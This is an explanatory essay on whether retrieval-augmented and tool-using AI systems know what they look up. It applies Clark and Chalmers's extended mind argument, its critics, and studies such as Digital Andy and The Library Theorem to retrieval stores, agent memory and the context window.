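# Extended and Distributed Knowledge in Retrieval-Augmented and Tool-Using AI Systems

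## What these systems are and what knowing requires

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next fragment, one at a time. Training on a very large body of writing sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Few people now use such a network by itself. Products built on it search the web, look through company files, read notes from earlier conversations and run small programs, so much of the information they give users comes from outside the weights. Philosophers have long argued about people who similarly rely on notebooks, calculators, colleagues and the word of strangers. Those arguments bear on whether an AI system knows the things it looks up, which part of it knows them if so, and what honesty requires when it passes them on.

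Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a museum is open until nine tonight, and it correctly says yes. The assistant could have arrived at this answer in four ways. The opening hours may have appeared in the training text, in which case the model can produce them from its weights. Search software may have fetched the museum's web page a second earlier. The assistant may have saved a note about the hours last week and just read it back. Or it may have had only a timetable, with hours that vary by season and public holiday, and run code to work out tonight's closing time.

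Whether the system knew that the museum was open until nine, and since when, depends on where it got the answer. If the answer was in the weights, the natural date is some point during training, long before anyone asked. If it came from a web page, the system came to know it a second ago, when it fetched the page, unless being able to fetch the page at any time already counts as knowing. If it came from a note saved last week, the system has known since then, provided that a file on a disk can serve as memory. If the system computed the answer, perhaps nobody had worked it out until the program ran, not even the person who drew up the timetable.

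### How the answer reaches the user

The *bare model* is the trained network alone, without search, tools or saved notes. Whatever it can produce about the museum comes from its *parametric memory*, the information that training has encoded in the weights. The weights contain no separate entry for the museum. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that removing most of the neurons in which earlier researchers had located a model's knowledge changed its predictions little. Parametric memory also includes nothing later than the training text, so if the museum changed its hours last month, the weights still encode the old ones.

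A model produces its next words from its weights and its *context*, the text it has been given at that moment: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any text added by other software. An *external store* is any collection outside the weights from which that software can fetch text, such as a database, a folder of documents or the web. The *deployed system* is the product people use. It combines the model with its instructions, retriever, tools and saved notes, through software that engineers call the harness.

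*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, fetches passages from an external store and places them in the context before the model answers. In a common design, some of the work happens before any question comes in. Software splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words. A second network, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers; its training has pushed passages on similar matters towards similar vectors. When the user asks about the museum, the same network turns the question into a vector *q*, and the software compares *q* with the vector *d* of each passage, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

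similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

A score near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The software puts the few highest-scoring passages in the context, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them, before the model begins to write.

The retrieval score measures how closely a passage matches the subject of the query, not whether the passage is true or current, so a leaflet from last winter can outrank tonight's notice of early closing. A passage in the context also doesn't always determine the answer. In a 2024 experiment that Augenstein describes, her group gave models passages that contradicted their parametric memory. The models switched to the passage's answer fairly easily for facts that never change, but less easily for facts that do, such as opening hours. Those models are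 now old, and the group's later work found that such direct contradictions were rare in real search results. Still, even when an answer is correct and the right web page is in the context, the answer may not have come from the page.

In the simplest form of RAG, the model plays no part in starting the search. Smart, Clowes and Clark analysed one such system, Digital Andy, in 2025. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) recounts that an outside application begins Digital Andy's retrieval and the language model passively receives the result. In *active retrieval*, the model's own output triggers the search through a *tool call*. The context describes the available tools, such as a search engine and a code interpreter, and the format for requesting each. When the model writes a request in that format, naming the tool and giving its inputs, the harness pauses the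 writing, carries out the request, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue. The model has no direct access to the web and only receives and writes text. It produces the timetable answer in the same way, except that the request contains a short program and the result is the program's output.

A system with *agent memory* writes notes to a file or database while it works, and loads or searches them in later sessions. Without such notes, a model that processed the museum's page on Monday keeps no trace of it on Tuesday, because the context is lost when the conversation ends and the weights don't change. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare such aids to a shopping list, which doesn't enlarge the shopper's memory but turns a hard recall task into an easy recognition task. They add that many of the largest gains in the reliability of practical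 systems have come from changes around the model rather than to the model itself.

### What knowing requires

Knowledge requires at least truth, so nobody can know that the museum is open until nine if it shuts at six. But a true belief may still not be knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of William, who flips a coin and confidently believes, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. A bare model with no information about this museum might similarly produce "nine" because that is a common closing time for museums that stay open late. The traditional remedy adds a third condition, so that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it.

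A justified belief can also be true by luck. Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher, imagined desert travellers who hurry towards what looks like water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot they happen to find water under a rock. The same can happen with the museum question. The search might return the page of a museum with the same name in another city, and both museums might close at nine. The answer would be true and based on an official page, but it would be true only by coincidence.

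Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to exclude such cases. One is *safety*, which requires that the belief be true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. *Reliabilism* drops justification and requires instead that a reliable process produced the belief. Fred Dretske liked this approach because it lets frogs and dogs know things without being able to give reasons, and the same feature makes it an obvious candidate for machines. No analysis has won general acceptance, and safety is hard to apply here because "nearby" is vague. Suppose a museum reviews its hours every spring and this year leaves them unchanged. A model that has last year's hours in its weights is right, but it is unclear whether a situation in which the museum changed them counts as nearby. Most of these philosophers agree that a belief that is true by mere luck is not knowledge. Bertrand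 Russell took this for granted in 1912, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* recalls, when he asked whether we ever know anything or merely sometimes believe what is true "by good luck".

The word "know" also has a looser use. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want to count right answers. Much technical writing on language models uses the word this way. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) trace this use to a standard test that counts a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". They set out five definitions of varying strictness from the philosophical literature and asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each.

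| Someone knows a proposition if … | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| it is true and they believe it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| it is true, they believe it, and they have a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| they know it, and no further analysis is possible | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| they reach it through intellectual virtue, which aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
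| they believe it, and the belief leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, about platypuses, it answered that they are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Under a strict reading of the true-belief definition, which requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the model believes, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. Under the justification definition it does, because it could produce a sound step-by-step explanation.

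Asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. More in both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, said such models could know things in theory. These 2024 opinions were about language models in general and do not show what the same people would think of a system with search. A proposal elsewhere in the paper is more useful for such a system. If a model draws a proposition from reliable text in its context, crediting it with knowledge in the virtue sense requires evidence that it actually used the text. That evidence could come from examining the network's internal workings, but a correct answer about the museum's hours would not be enough.

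When a system began to know something depends on the distinction between *occurrent* and *standing* beliefs. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. The belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. At other times it is a standing belief, which she holds without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains standing belief as a disposition. The sentence "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true even while she is asleep, because it describes what she would do in the right conditions.

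Hours stored in the weights fit this pattern fairly well, since an idle model has a stable disposition to give them when asked. Hours on a web page that nobody has fetched fit it badly if the believer is the bare model, but rather better if the believer is the deployed system, which would fetch the page and answer correctly whenever asked. The saved note resembles the notebook of Otto, the forgetful man in Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument that a mind can extend beyond the head.

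### Quasi-belief and the candidate knowers

On most accounts, knowing includes believing, and whether language models believe anything is disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein address this dispute in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, using theories of representation and of dispositions to act. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to proceed without settling it. A system has a *quasi-belief* that the museum is open until nine if an observer can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes so. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that this is all there is to believing. Chalmers uses their criterion but leaves open whether it captures real belief.

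This neutrality has a drawback. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, point out that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a system that believes from one that merely acts as if it did. Language models call for particular caution because they are trained to reproduce the way people talk, so imitation could explain their behaviour. This matters less for the museum question than it might, because we can still ask of a quasi-belief whether the answer is true, whether it is true by luck and where it came from.

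A quasi-belief must at least help predict what a system will do, which can be tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the same uncertain question in 16 forms, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of a model's answers to infer its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse, which is consistent with the confusion about platypuses. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny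 that the number is a belief.

They also tested whether such beliefs attach to the weights or to the weights plus a particular context. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then used each stretch of reasoning as the context for repeated questions. About half of the variation in the models' probabilities for a case depended on which stretch of reasoning preceded the questions. So two conversations with the same model can contain different quasi-beliefs, even before either includes a search result.

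There are four main candidates for the knower in the museum case. The bare model has, at best, the opening hours that were current when its training text ended. The model with a filled context also has tonight's web page, if the page was loaded into its context. The deployed system also has the notes it did not load and the passages its retriever ranked too low to use. The operating company has staff, contracts and perhaps an email from yesterday in which a customer complained about wrong opening hours. Chalmers thinks that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, which comes closest to the model with a filled context. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that added components give the model no beliefs but improve the practice around it by tying its output to documents and checks.

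To deceive someone is to mislead them knowingly, so a charge of dishonesty has to name a party that both gave the answer and knew it was wrong. If the retriever found a notice of early closing but the harness dropped it before it reached the context, the model passed on what it quasi-believed. The deployed system, or the company behind it, still gave an answer that its own records contradicted.

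## The extended mind argument and its critics

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes an imaginary man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down new information and looks it up when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs, just as other people's brains hold theirs. They argued in two stages, first about thinking and then about belief.

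### From a video game to a notebook

The first stage uses Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that using the button takes about 300 milliseconds, while mental rotation takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to check whether a shape will fit, not only to position it. A future player might have a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does, and using it would seem to be part of her thinking. The button does the same computation, and the obvious difference is that it is outside her head. Denying that using the button is part of thinking for that reason alone would assume the point in dispute.

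Clark and Chalmers generalised from such cases. They claimed that, while someone works on a task, a part of the world is part of her thinking if it does a job that we would unhesitatingly count as part of her thinking had it happened in her head. Clark's later defence of the argument, *Memento's Revenge*, calls this the *parity principle* and describes it as a rule of thumb.

The second stage compares Otto with Inga, whose memory is normal. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks there too. The argument then runs:

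1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. This was a standing belief.
2. Stored information counts as a standing belief because of the role it plays: it is there when the person needs it, and it guides what she thinks and does.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays this role for him.
4. Lying outside the head does not by itself disqualify something from being a belief.
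5. So Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

The second premise is a form of *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, not what it is made of. Most objections target the third premise. Critics point out that Otto might lose his notebook, but a surgeon might also damage Inga's memory. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps. Looking something up is slower than remembering it, but someone whose memory was poorly connected to the rest of her brain would still have beliefs. These replies show that no single difference is enough to deny Otto the belief, but they leave open whether all the differences together are.

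Clark and Chalmers also imagined Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto inside the skin but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. They concluded that the two men have different beliefs and that the difference lies in the notebooks. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that a person's surroundings help determine what her thoughts are about, but the twins in their examples behave identically, while Otto and his twin end up in different places.

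Clark and Chalmers argued that we *ought* to use the word "belief" broadly enough to cover Otto's case, because the wider notion would be more useful in explanation. They did not insist that English speakers would ordinarily say Otto has the belief, so their conclusion is partly a recommendation about how to use the word.

### The four integration conditions

A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not give him standing beliefs. To explain why the notebook does, Clark and Chalmers listed four features of his case, the integration conditions:

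1. Availability: the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: when he retrieves the information, he accepts it automatically.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

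Clark and Chalmers considered the first three conditions crucial but called the status of the fourth, past conscious endorsement, "arguable". A person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously accepting it. If ordinary beliefs don't require past endorsement, it seems arbitrary to require it for Otto's. In a footnote, they add that the condition may make belief depend partly on the past, and suggest that one could either drop it or keep it while relying mainly on present features.

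Clark later restated the conditions without the fourth, past endorsement, and spelled out the third: the person should not usually subject the information to critical scrutiny, and should trust it about as much as a clear memory. By this test Otto's notebook qualifies and a book in Clark's home library does not. But in 2008, as Heersmink and Sutton recount in *Cognition and the Web*, Clark wrote that leaving out past endorsement would lead to an explosion of potential standing beliefs, a problem now known as cognitive bloat. Heersmink and Sutton add that the conditions are matters of degree. The 1998 paper allows for this: if the owner of a personal organiser often answers "I don't know" without opening it, its contents count less clearly among her beliefs, and some cases may have no definite answer.

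### The Otto two-step

The most common response, according to Clark, is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook. That belief leads him to look, and looking gives him a new belief about which street the museum is on. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". This response also changes the account of Twin Otto, since the two men can share all their beliefs about the museum until they open their notebooks.

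Clark replies with an "Inga 2-step", in which we could say that Inga at first believed only that the address was in her memory, and that consulting her memory gave her a new belief. Nobody describes her this way, because she normally uses her memory without thinking about it. Otto uses his notebook without thinking about it too, so mentioning it in every explanation of his actions would take, in the words of the 1998 paper, "one step too many".

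The reply works for Otto as described, but not for everyone who keeps notes. Someone who thinks "I must have written that down somewhere" and goes to look has a belief about her notes, and that belief explains her search. Even Otto's actions sometimes can't be explained without mentioning the notebook. Martin Davies pointed out to Clark that Otto could misread his own handwriting. Clark answered that Inga can also misremember because something goes wrong during recall. Otto's error still differs from Inga's because it involves his eyes.

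In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers considers by far the strongest objection to be that Otto has to look at his notebook to use it. If the mind consists of what happens between perception and action, anything a person must look at in order to use lies outside it. The original paper had suggested that if Otto and his notebook are viewed as one system, reading an entry isn't perception. Chalmers now calls this "something of a stretch", since Otto plainly sees the page.

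The objection also explains why leading critics of the extended mind accept a different case, described by Clark. Diva loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through a silicon circuit outside her head, connected directly to her brain. The critics agree that her thinking extends into the circuit. Chalmers therefore restates the thesis to cover only external things that a person interacts with through perception and action. His best reply to the objection is to give up the boundary, though this disrupts some of our usual ways of thinking, because a belief in a notebook can explain behaviour very much as a belief in the head does. He does not think the objection is decisive, but he has doubts about the thesis himself.

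### Coupling and the mark of the cognitive

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa describe what they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. They illustrate it by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, with an answer they invent for Clark, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." A nerve that makes a muscle contract is closely connected to the muscle but is not part of it. By the same reasoning, they argue, Otto could carry his notebook everywhere, use it constantly and trust it completely without its becoming part of his memory.

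Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, starts with a neuron in a monkey's visual system. The neuron does not think that there is a spiral in front of the monkey, but it is part of an animal that may think so. Similarly, nobody claims that a pencil or notebook thinks. The question is when such an object becomes part of a larger system that does, and the integration conditions were meant to identify the kind of connection required. Chalmers adds that the argument never inferred directly from an object's connection to a system that it was part of that system, because the argument relied on the parity principle.

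This answers the charge of fallacy as far as the 1998 argument is concerned. Other arguments may be less careful: Aizawa (2012), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, maintains that even the simplest forms of the inference remain common in the literature. But the defence puts great weight on parity, and nobody can apply the parity principle without some idea of which processes would count as thinking if they took place in the head. *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2012) concludes that the principle does not settle what is cognitive and that we need another criterion.

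Adams and Aizawa demand such a criterion, a *mark of the cognitive*, and propose one with two parts. First, a cognitive process must involve *non-derived content*, which is content whose meaning does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from how English speakers use them, while brain states, on this view, get theirs in some other way. A community can agree that a white flag means surrender, but it cannot agree on a meaning for a set of neurons, because it has no way to pick out the right ones.

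Clark answers by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed text that they can later recall and read. He argues that we would surely count this as memory, although the stored words have only conventional meanings. He adds that when Otto reads his notebook, the process as a whole includes brain states with whatever special kind of meaning thought requires. The Martian case is a strong reply for anyone who shares Clark's intuition, but someone who believes that memory must be more than stored text that is read later could deny that either the Martians' pictures or Otto's notebook entries are memories.

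The second part of the proposal concerns causes. Human memory shows regularities, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Adams and Aizawa doubt that one science of thinking could cover people together with their tools, because notebooks, tattoos and photograph albums work in so many different ways. Clark responds that the brain's own mechanisms may be just as varied. Conscious sight and the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand may work differently, but both help produce intelligent behaviour. Adams and Aizawa answer that the brain can develop only a limited range of mechanisms, whereas people can make tools of any kind.

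Chalmers argues that requiring a human psychological profile for thinking leads to "human chauvinism", because it would exclude creatures built differently. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their criterion is only one proposal. They accept that extended thinking is possible, which *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* treats as a familiar consequence of functionalism, but they deny that ordinary tool use is an example of it.

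### Used by the mind or part of it

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) offers a rival account called *embedded cognition*. On this account, human thinking relies on outside aids far more than psychologists once supposed, but those aids are tools the mind uses rather than parts of it. A historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Likewise, we may need to mention the notebook to understand Otto without counting it as part of his mind. Rupert argues that if both accounts explain the facts equally well, we should prefer the one that changes existing theory less.

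Rupert supports this point with the past-endorsement condition, which requires that Otto consciously accepted the notebook's information at some earlier time. Defenders of Otto's belief need this condition to avoid crediting people with far too many beliefs. But it means that an act of conscious acceptance in Otto's head decides what the notebook contributes to his mind. This gives the head a special status and makes it natural to describe the notebook as something Otto uses. Rupert grants that a belief could still have parts outside the head, but he sees less reason to say so.

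Keith Butler had argued that the brain has a similar priority because it always makes the final decision about what a person does. Clark objects that the same test would exclude much of the brain from the mind. Long-term memory doesn't make final decisions either, and if only the frontal lobes do, only they would count as the mind.

Rupert's more detailed evidence comes from experiments on memory. In one type, people learn a list of married couples, then hear that everyone has divorced and remarried, and have to learn the new couples. This takes them longer than learning the first list because the old pairs interfere. Someone who had written down both lists could read the second. In another experiment, by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people who made up their own sentence linking words such as "cow" and "ball" remembered the pair better than people who read a ready-made sentence. There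 is no reason to expect a written entry to be easier to look up because its owner composed it. Rupert did not test people with notebooks, but these predictions are probably safe. He concludes that memory and written notes are different kinds of thing for a science of the mind, and that a category broad enough to include both would explain very little. He also argues that the extra step in explaining Otto's behaviour is not redundant, because it explains why Otto and a person relying on memory perform differently.

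Clark accepts such differences. A clever questioner might give Inga a false memory of the colour of a car in an accident, but the same trick would not alter a note. He claims that once a person retrieves the information, it guides her answers and actions in the same way whichever store it came from. In *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, he argues that the embedded view, rather than the extended view, risks obscuring something in these cases.

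The experiments show that notes don't behave like human memory, but they don't rule out beliefs being stored in notes, because everyday talk of belief serves a different purpose. A psychologist predicting how quickly Otto will learn a list has to know that he uses a notebook, while a friend predicting which street he will walk to needs only the address. But the friend could make the same prediction by saying that Otto has the address written down and always checks it. If the two descriptions predict equally well, Rupert's preference for the smaller change counts against extending the mind. Clark and Chalmers need to show that their wider notion of belief explains something this plainer description leaves out, and the museum example alone does not show this.

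### From process to belief to knowledge

The Tetris argument, if it works, shows only that a *process* of thinking can extend beyond the head, since the button rotates shapes but stores no beliefs. Clark and Chalmers acknowledged that someone could accept extended processing and still hold that the brain alone determines what a person believes. To argue for extended *belief*, they needed the further premises that playing the right role is enough for a standing belief and that the notebook entry plays that role.

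Extended *knowledge* requires more than extended belief, since a belief that is false, like Twin Otto's, or true only by luck is not knowledge. Suppose a prankster replaces the addresses in Otto's notebook with random ones and happens to write "53rd Street" beside the museum. Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto believes information that someone else has slipped into the notebook. If he does, he is right about the museum only by luck. Moving from belief to knowledge therefore requires a premise about how Otto acquired and kept the information. The premise could be that the method was reliable, that he had good reason to trust it or, on a view discussed in Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, that his true belief is to the credit of his own abilities.

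Clark does speak of knowledge when he discusses Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. Clark writes that these can add to Leonard's long-term knowledge, as well as to his beliefs, if they meet the conditions. Terry Dartnall objected that a chip in his head containing a treatise on nuclear physics would not give him knowledge of nuclear physics, especially if he couldn't read the language. Clark replied that learning a Latin text by heart seems to give a person some kind of knowledge even if she doesn't understand it. But she then knows the text's wording without knowing whether what it says is true. Otto has a better claim to knowledge than Dartnall would with his chip, because Otto understands his own entries.

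Automatic endorsement creates a further difficulty. Kim Sterelny observed that other people can tamper with notebooks, unlike signals within the body, so a sensible person has reason to check them. But checking makes Otto's notebook less like memory. In *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, Clark presents this as a dilemma, since the more something looks like part of the mind's machinery, the less it looks like something the person uses skill to assess as evidence. His solution is that some of the checking can happen unconsciously, and his example draws on the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. Otto might then hesitate over an entry in unfamiliar handwriting without habitually doubting his notebook. If he would act on any entry, whoever had written it, the notebook might still give him beliefs, but his claim to know what he read there would be much weaker.

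## Whether a retrieval store or agent memory is part of the system's mind

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) apply the extended mind argument to Digital Andy, a language model system they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy from a database of his writings. They concluded that the database is not to the model what the notebook is to Otto, mainly because of how the system's searches start. Many newer systems start their own searches and keep their own notes, so the question needs to be asked again for them.

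### Digital Andy

The database held 58 publications with Clark as first author: 7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited works, almost a million words in all. Smart and colleagues split this text into 7,931 paragraphs and again into 1,086 sections, and stored the two sets separately. When a user typed a question, the Digital Andy App fetched either the 20 paragraphs or the 5 sections closest to it, and sent them with the question in a prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the prompt, Smart and colleagues instructed the model to use the retrieved information without explicitly mentioning that it was doing so. They used a separate instruction to make it impersonate Clark.

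They put 20 questions to the model under four conditions:

- with paragraph retrieval;
- with section retrieval;
- with no retrieval and the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant;
- with no retrieval but the instruction to impersonate Clark.

The builders took the first answer each time and judged its quality informally. When asked "Who is Otto?", the model with the standard instruction commented on the Germanic origins of the name. With either kind of retrieval, it identified the man with the notebook. To their surprise, it also identified him without retrieval when instructed to impersonate Clark. The same thing happened with "wideware", a term from Clark's work that the model had called unfamiliar under the standard instruction.

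Paragraph and section retrieval did about equally well on these questions, but only paragraph retrieval produced the right answer to another question, about Clark's cat, Lolo. According to the App's log of retrieved passages, the top-ranked paragraph, from a 2003 book, mentioned Lolo, while section retrieval returned nothing about her. Sections average more than a thousand tokens, and a single vector represents each one, so a passing remark about a cat hardly affects it. Both stores were made from the same text, so if storing a sentence were enough for belief, both versions of Digital Andy would have had the same beliefs about the cat.

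### The redundancy problem

Otto needs his notebook because, we assume, the museum's address is not in his brain. GPT-3.5's answers without retrieval, however, suggest that its weights already encoded a good deal of Clark's philosophy. If the weights already hold the answer, it is unclear what the database contributes, which Smart and colleagues call the *redundancy problem*.

Smart and colleagues respond with a version of the Inga story in which she remembers where the museum is but looks it up in a notebook anyway. The notebook then guides her just as Otto's guides him, and it seems irrelevant that she could have managed without it. Someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper might also be able to do it in her head, but this doesn't change what the paper contributes when she uses it. They conclude that overlap is harmless as long as the retrieved text influences the answer. If Inga read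 her notebook and then ignored it, her belief would not depend on it.

This reply is more convincing for processes than for beliefs. Inga would still believe the museum was on 53rd Street if she lost the notebook, so we don't need the notebook to explain why she believes it. Similarly, a database that duplicates information in the weights can help produce an answer without adding to what the model quasi-believes. It adds quasi-beliefs only where the weights lack the information or are out of date, as with Clark's cat or a museum's new opening hours. The builders point out that the overlap arose because they chose a well-known philosopher, and would not have arisen with unpublished work.

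They also give reasons to think that the retrieved text influenced some of the answers, although this evidence doesn't show which ones. The model occasionally mentioned the retrieved information despite the instruction not to. It also connected the "Dark Room Problem" with predictive processing, a theory of the brain prominent in Clark's work, only when it used retrieval.

### A store that the model bypasses

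*The Library Theorem* examines what happens when a model has a good store and doesn't use it. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, first calculates the cost of finding one item in a store of *N* pages, each small enough to fit in the model's context. Without an index, the model has to open pages one after another. This takes (*N* + 1)/2 reads on average if the item is equally likely to be on any page, and *N* at worst. With an index in which each page points to *b* others, the number of reads is at most

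⌈log<sub>*b*</sub> *N*⌉ + 1

For a million pages and *b* = 100, this takes four reads instead of about half a million on average. Database designers have relied on this result since the 1970s, and Mainen applies it to language models.

He argues in the discussion that a model with an indexed store is a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only if it actually consults the store. This claim about minds doesn't follow from the theorem. The evidence comes from a lookup task he gave to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. With 500 random strings to search, the model opened a median of 21 pages without the index and one page with it. When he scrambled the index, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, so the model must have been using it.

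The results were very different when the store held encyclopedia facts about English words, many of them probably familiar from training. With 200 entries and a two-level index, accuracy was 27%. In most trials the model never opened a page of facts and instead generated plausible answers from its weights until it ran out of tokens. Mainen attributes this to the familiar content, but the same model scored 100% on 200 such entries with a simpler one-level index, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. A newer model, GPT-5.4, made no errors on random strings, the only content for which he reports its results, so current models may be less prone to this failure.

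Still, the experiment makes the redundancy problem observable. The store was correct and well organised, and the model had the tools to search it, but in most trials the store contributed nothing. Such a store fails the availability condition, because the model doesn't consult it when it is relevant.

### The agency problem

Otto opens his notebook himself, but in Digital Andy the App receives the question, searches the database, writes the prompt, calls the model and displays the result. Smart and colleagues call this the *agency problem*. They compare it with a case where a helper named George looks things up for Otto. If George acts on Otto's request, or watches him and anticipates what he will need, Otto's mind might still extend to the notebook. But the model never calls on the App, so one could just as well say that the model is part of the App's extended processing.

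They therefore concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system. According to a footnote, this is the view of the lead author, Paul Smart, and the three authors don't all agree on how much the agency problem matters.

There are good reasons to disagree. People don't always remember things deliberately. A tune can remind someone of a holiday they weren't trying to recall, and the memory is still theirs. If memories in the head don't have to be recalled deliberately, the parity principle gives no obvious reason to hold a database to a stricter standard. The verdict also depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. Smart and colleagues first define it as the model together with the retrieved information, but when they discuss agency they equate it with the model alone. If it refers to the whole deployed system, then it does start its own searches. But the database is then an ordinary part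 of that system, like its other software, so there is no need to say that anything has been extended.

Active retrieval changes the case for the model alone. In the version Smart and colleagues describe, the system uses the probabilities of the words in the model's first attempt to estimate whether the answer will be good, and searches if they are too low. This addresses both problems, because the model's own output triggers the search, and only when the weights seem inadequate. Smart and one of those colleagues, Clowes, go further in *Building AGI One Word at a Time* (2026), arguing that models build "extended mechanisms" when they call a search engine, run code or reason step by step in writing. One of their examples is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". This is hard for models because they process text in fragments longer than a letter, but they can write a three-line program that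 does it. The example supports extended processing, but a program that runs once to answer one question does not give the model a standing belief.

Active retrieval can also fail when the model's knowledge is out of date. If the museum has changed its hours since training, the model may assign high probability to the old ones and therefore not search. Software that automatically searched for every question about opening hours would be more reliable, but it would bring back the agency problem. Mainen's remedy for bypassing involves a similar trade-off, because he recommends that language models build the indexes and ordinary programs do the lookups.

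### The conditions applied to four resources

The table applies the integration conditions to four resources, with the model in Otto's place. It assumes the model can start its own searches.

| Condition | Fixed company database | Open web search | Notes the model wrote itself | Current context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Passes if the system searches it whenever it is relevant | Weak: the model may not search, and pages change or disappear | Passes if the system reads the notes often enough | Passes until the conversation ends |
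| Easy access | Passes if searches find the right passage | Weak: depends on search engines and websites that others control | Passes if the notes are well organised | Passes, though less well when the context is very long |
| Automatic endorsement | Passes if the system treats it as authoritative | Fails for a careful system | Often passes | Depends on where the text came from |
| Past endorsement | Fails | Fails | Disputed | Passes at most for the model's own words |

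Past endorsement is the only condition the company database fails outright, because other people wrote it and the model never accepted its contents. Engineers could have the model check every entry and save the ones it accepts, but that would turn the database into agent memory. This wouldn't work for open web search, since nobody can check pages that don't exist yet. Web search also fails automatic endorsement, and for a good reason, because a system that accepted every page it found would meet the condition but be less reliable.

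The context window does best on access, but it is an odd candidate for a store of beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the context to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge and external storage to a notebook. On this comparison, a closing time in the context is something the system has in mind at the moment, closer to an occurrent belief than a standing one. Mainen thinks the human and machine mechanisms are too different for us to conclude much from the comparison. In any case, the context mixes the model's own words with web pages and the user's input, so something can't count as believed just because it is in the context.

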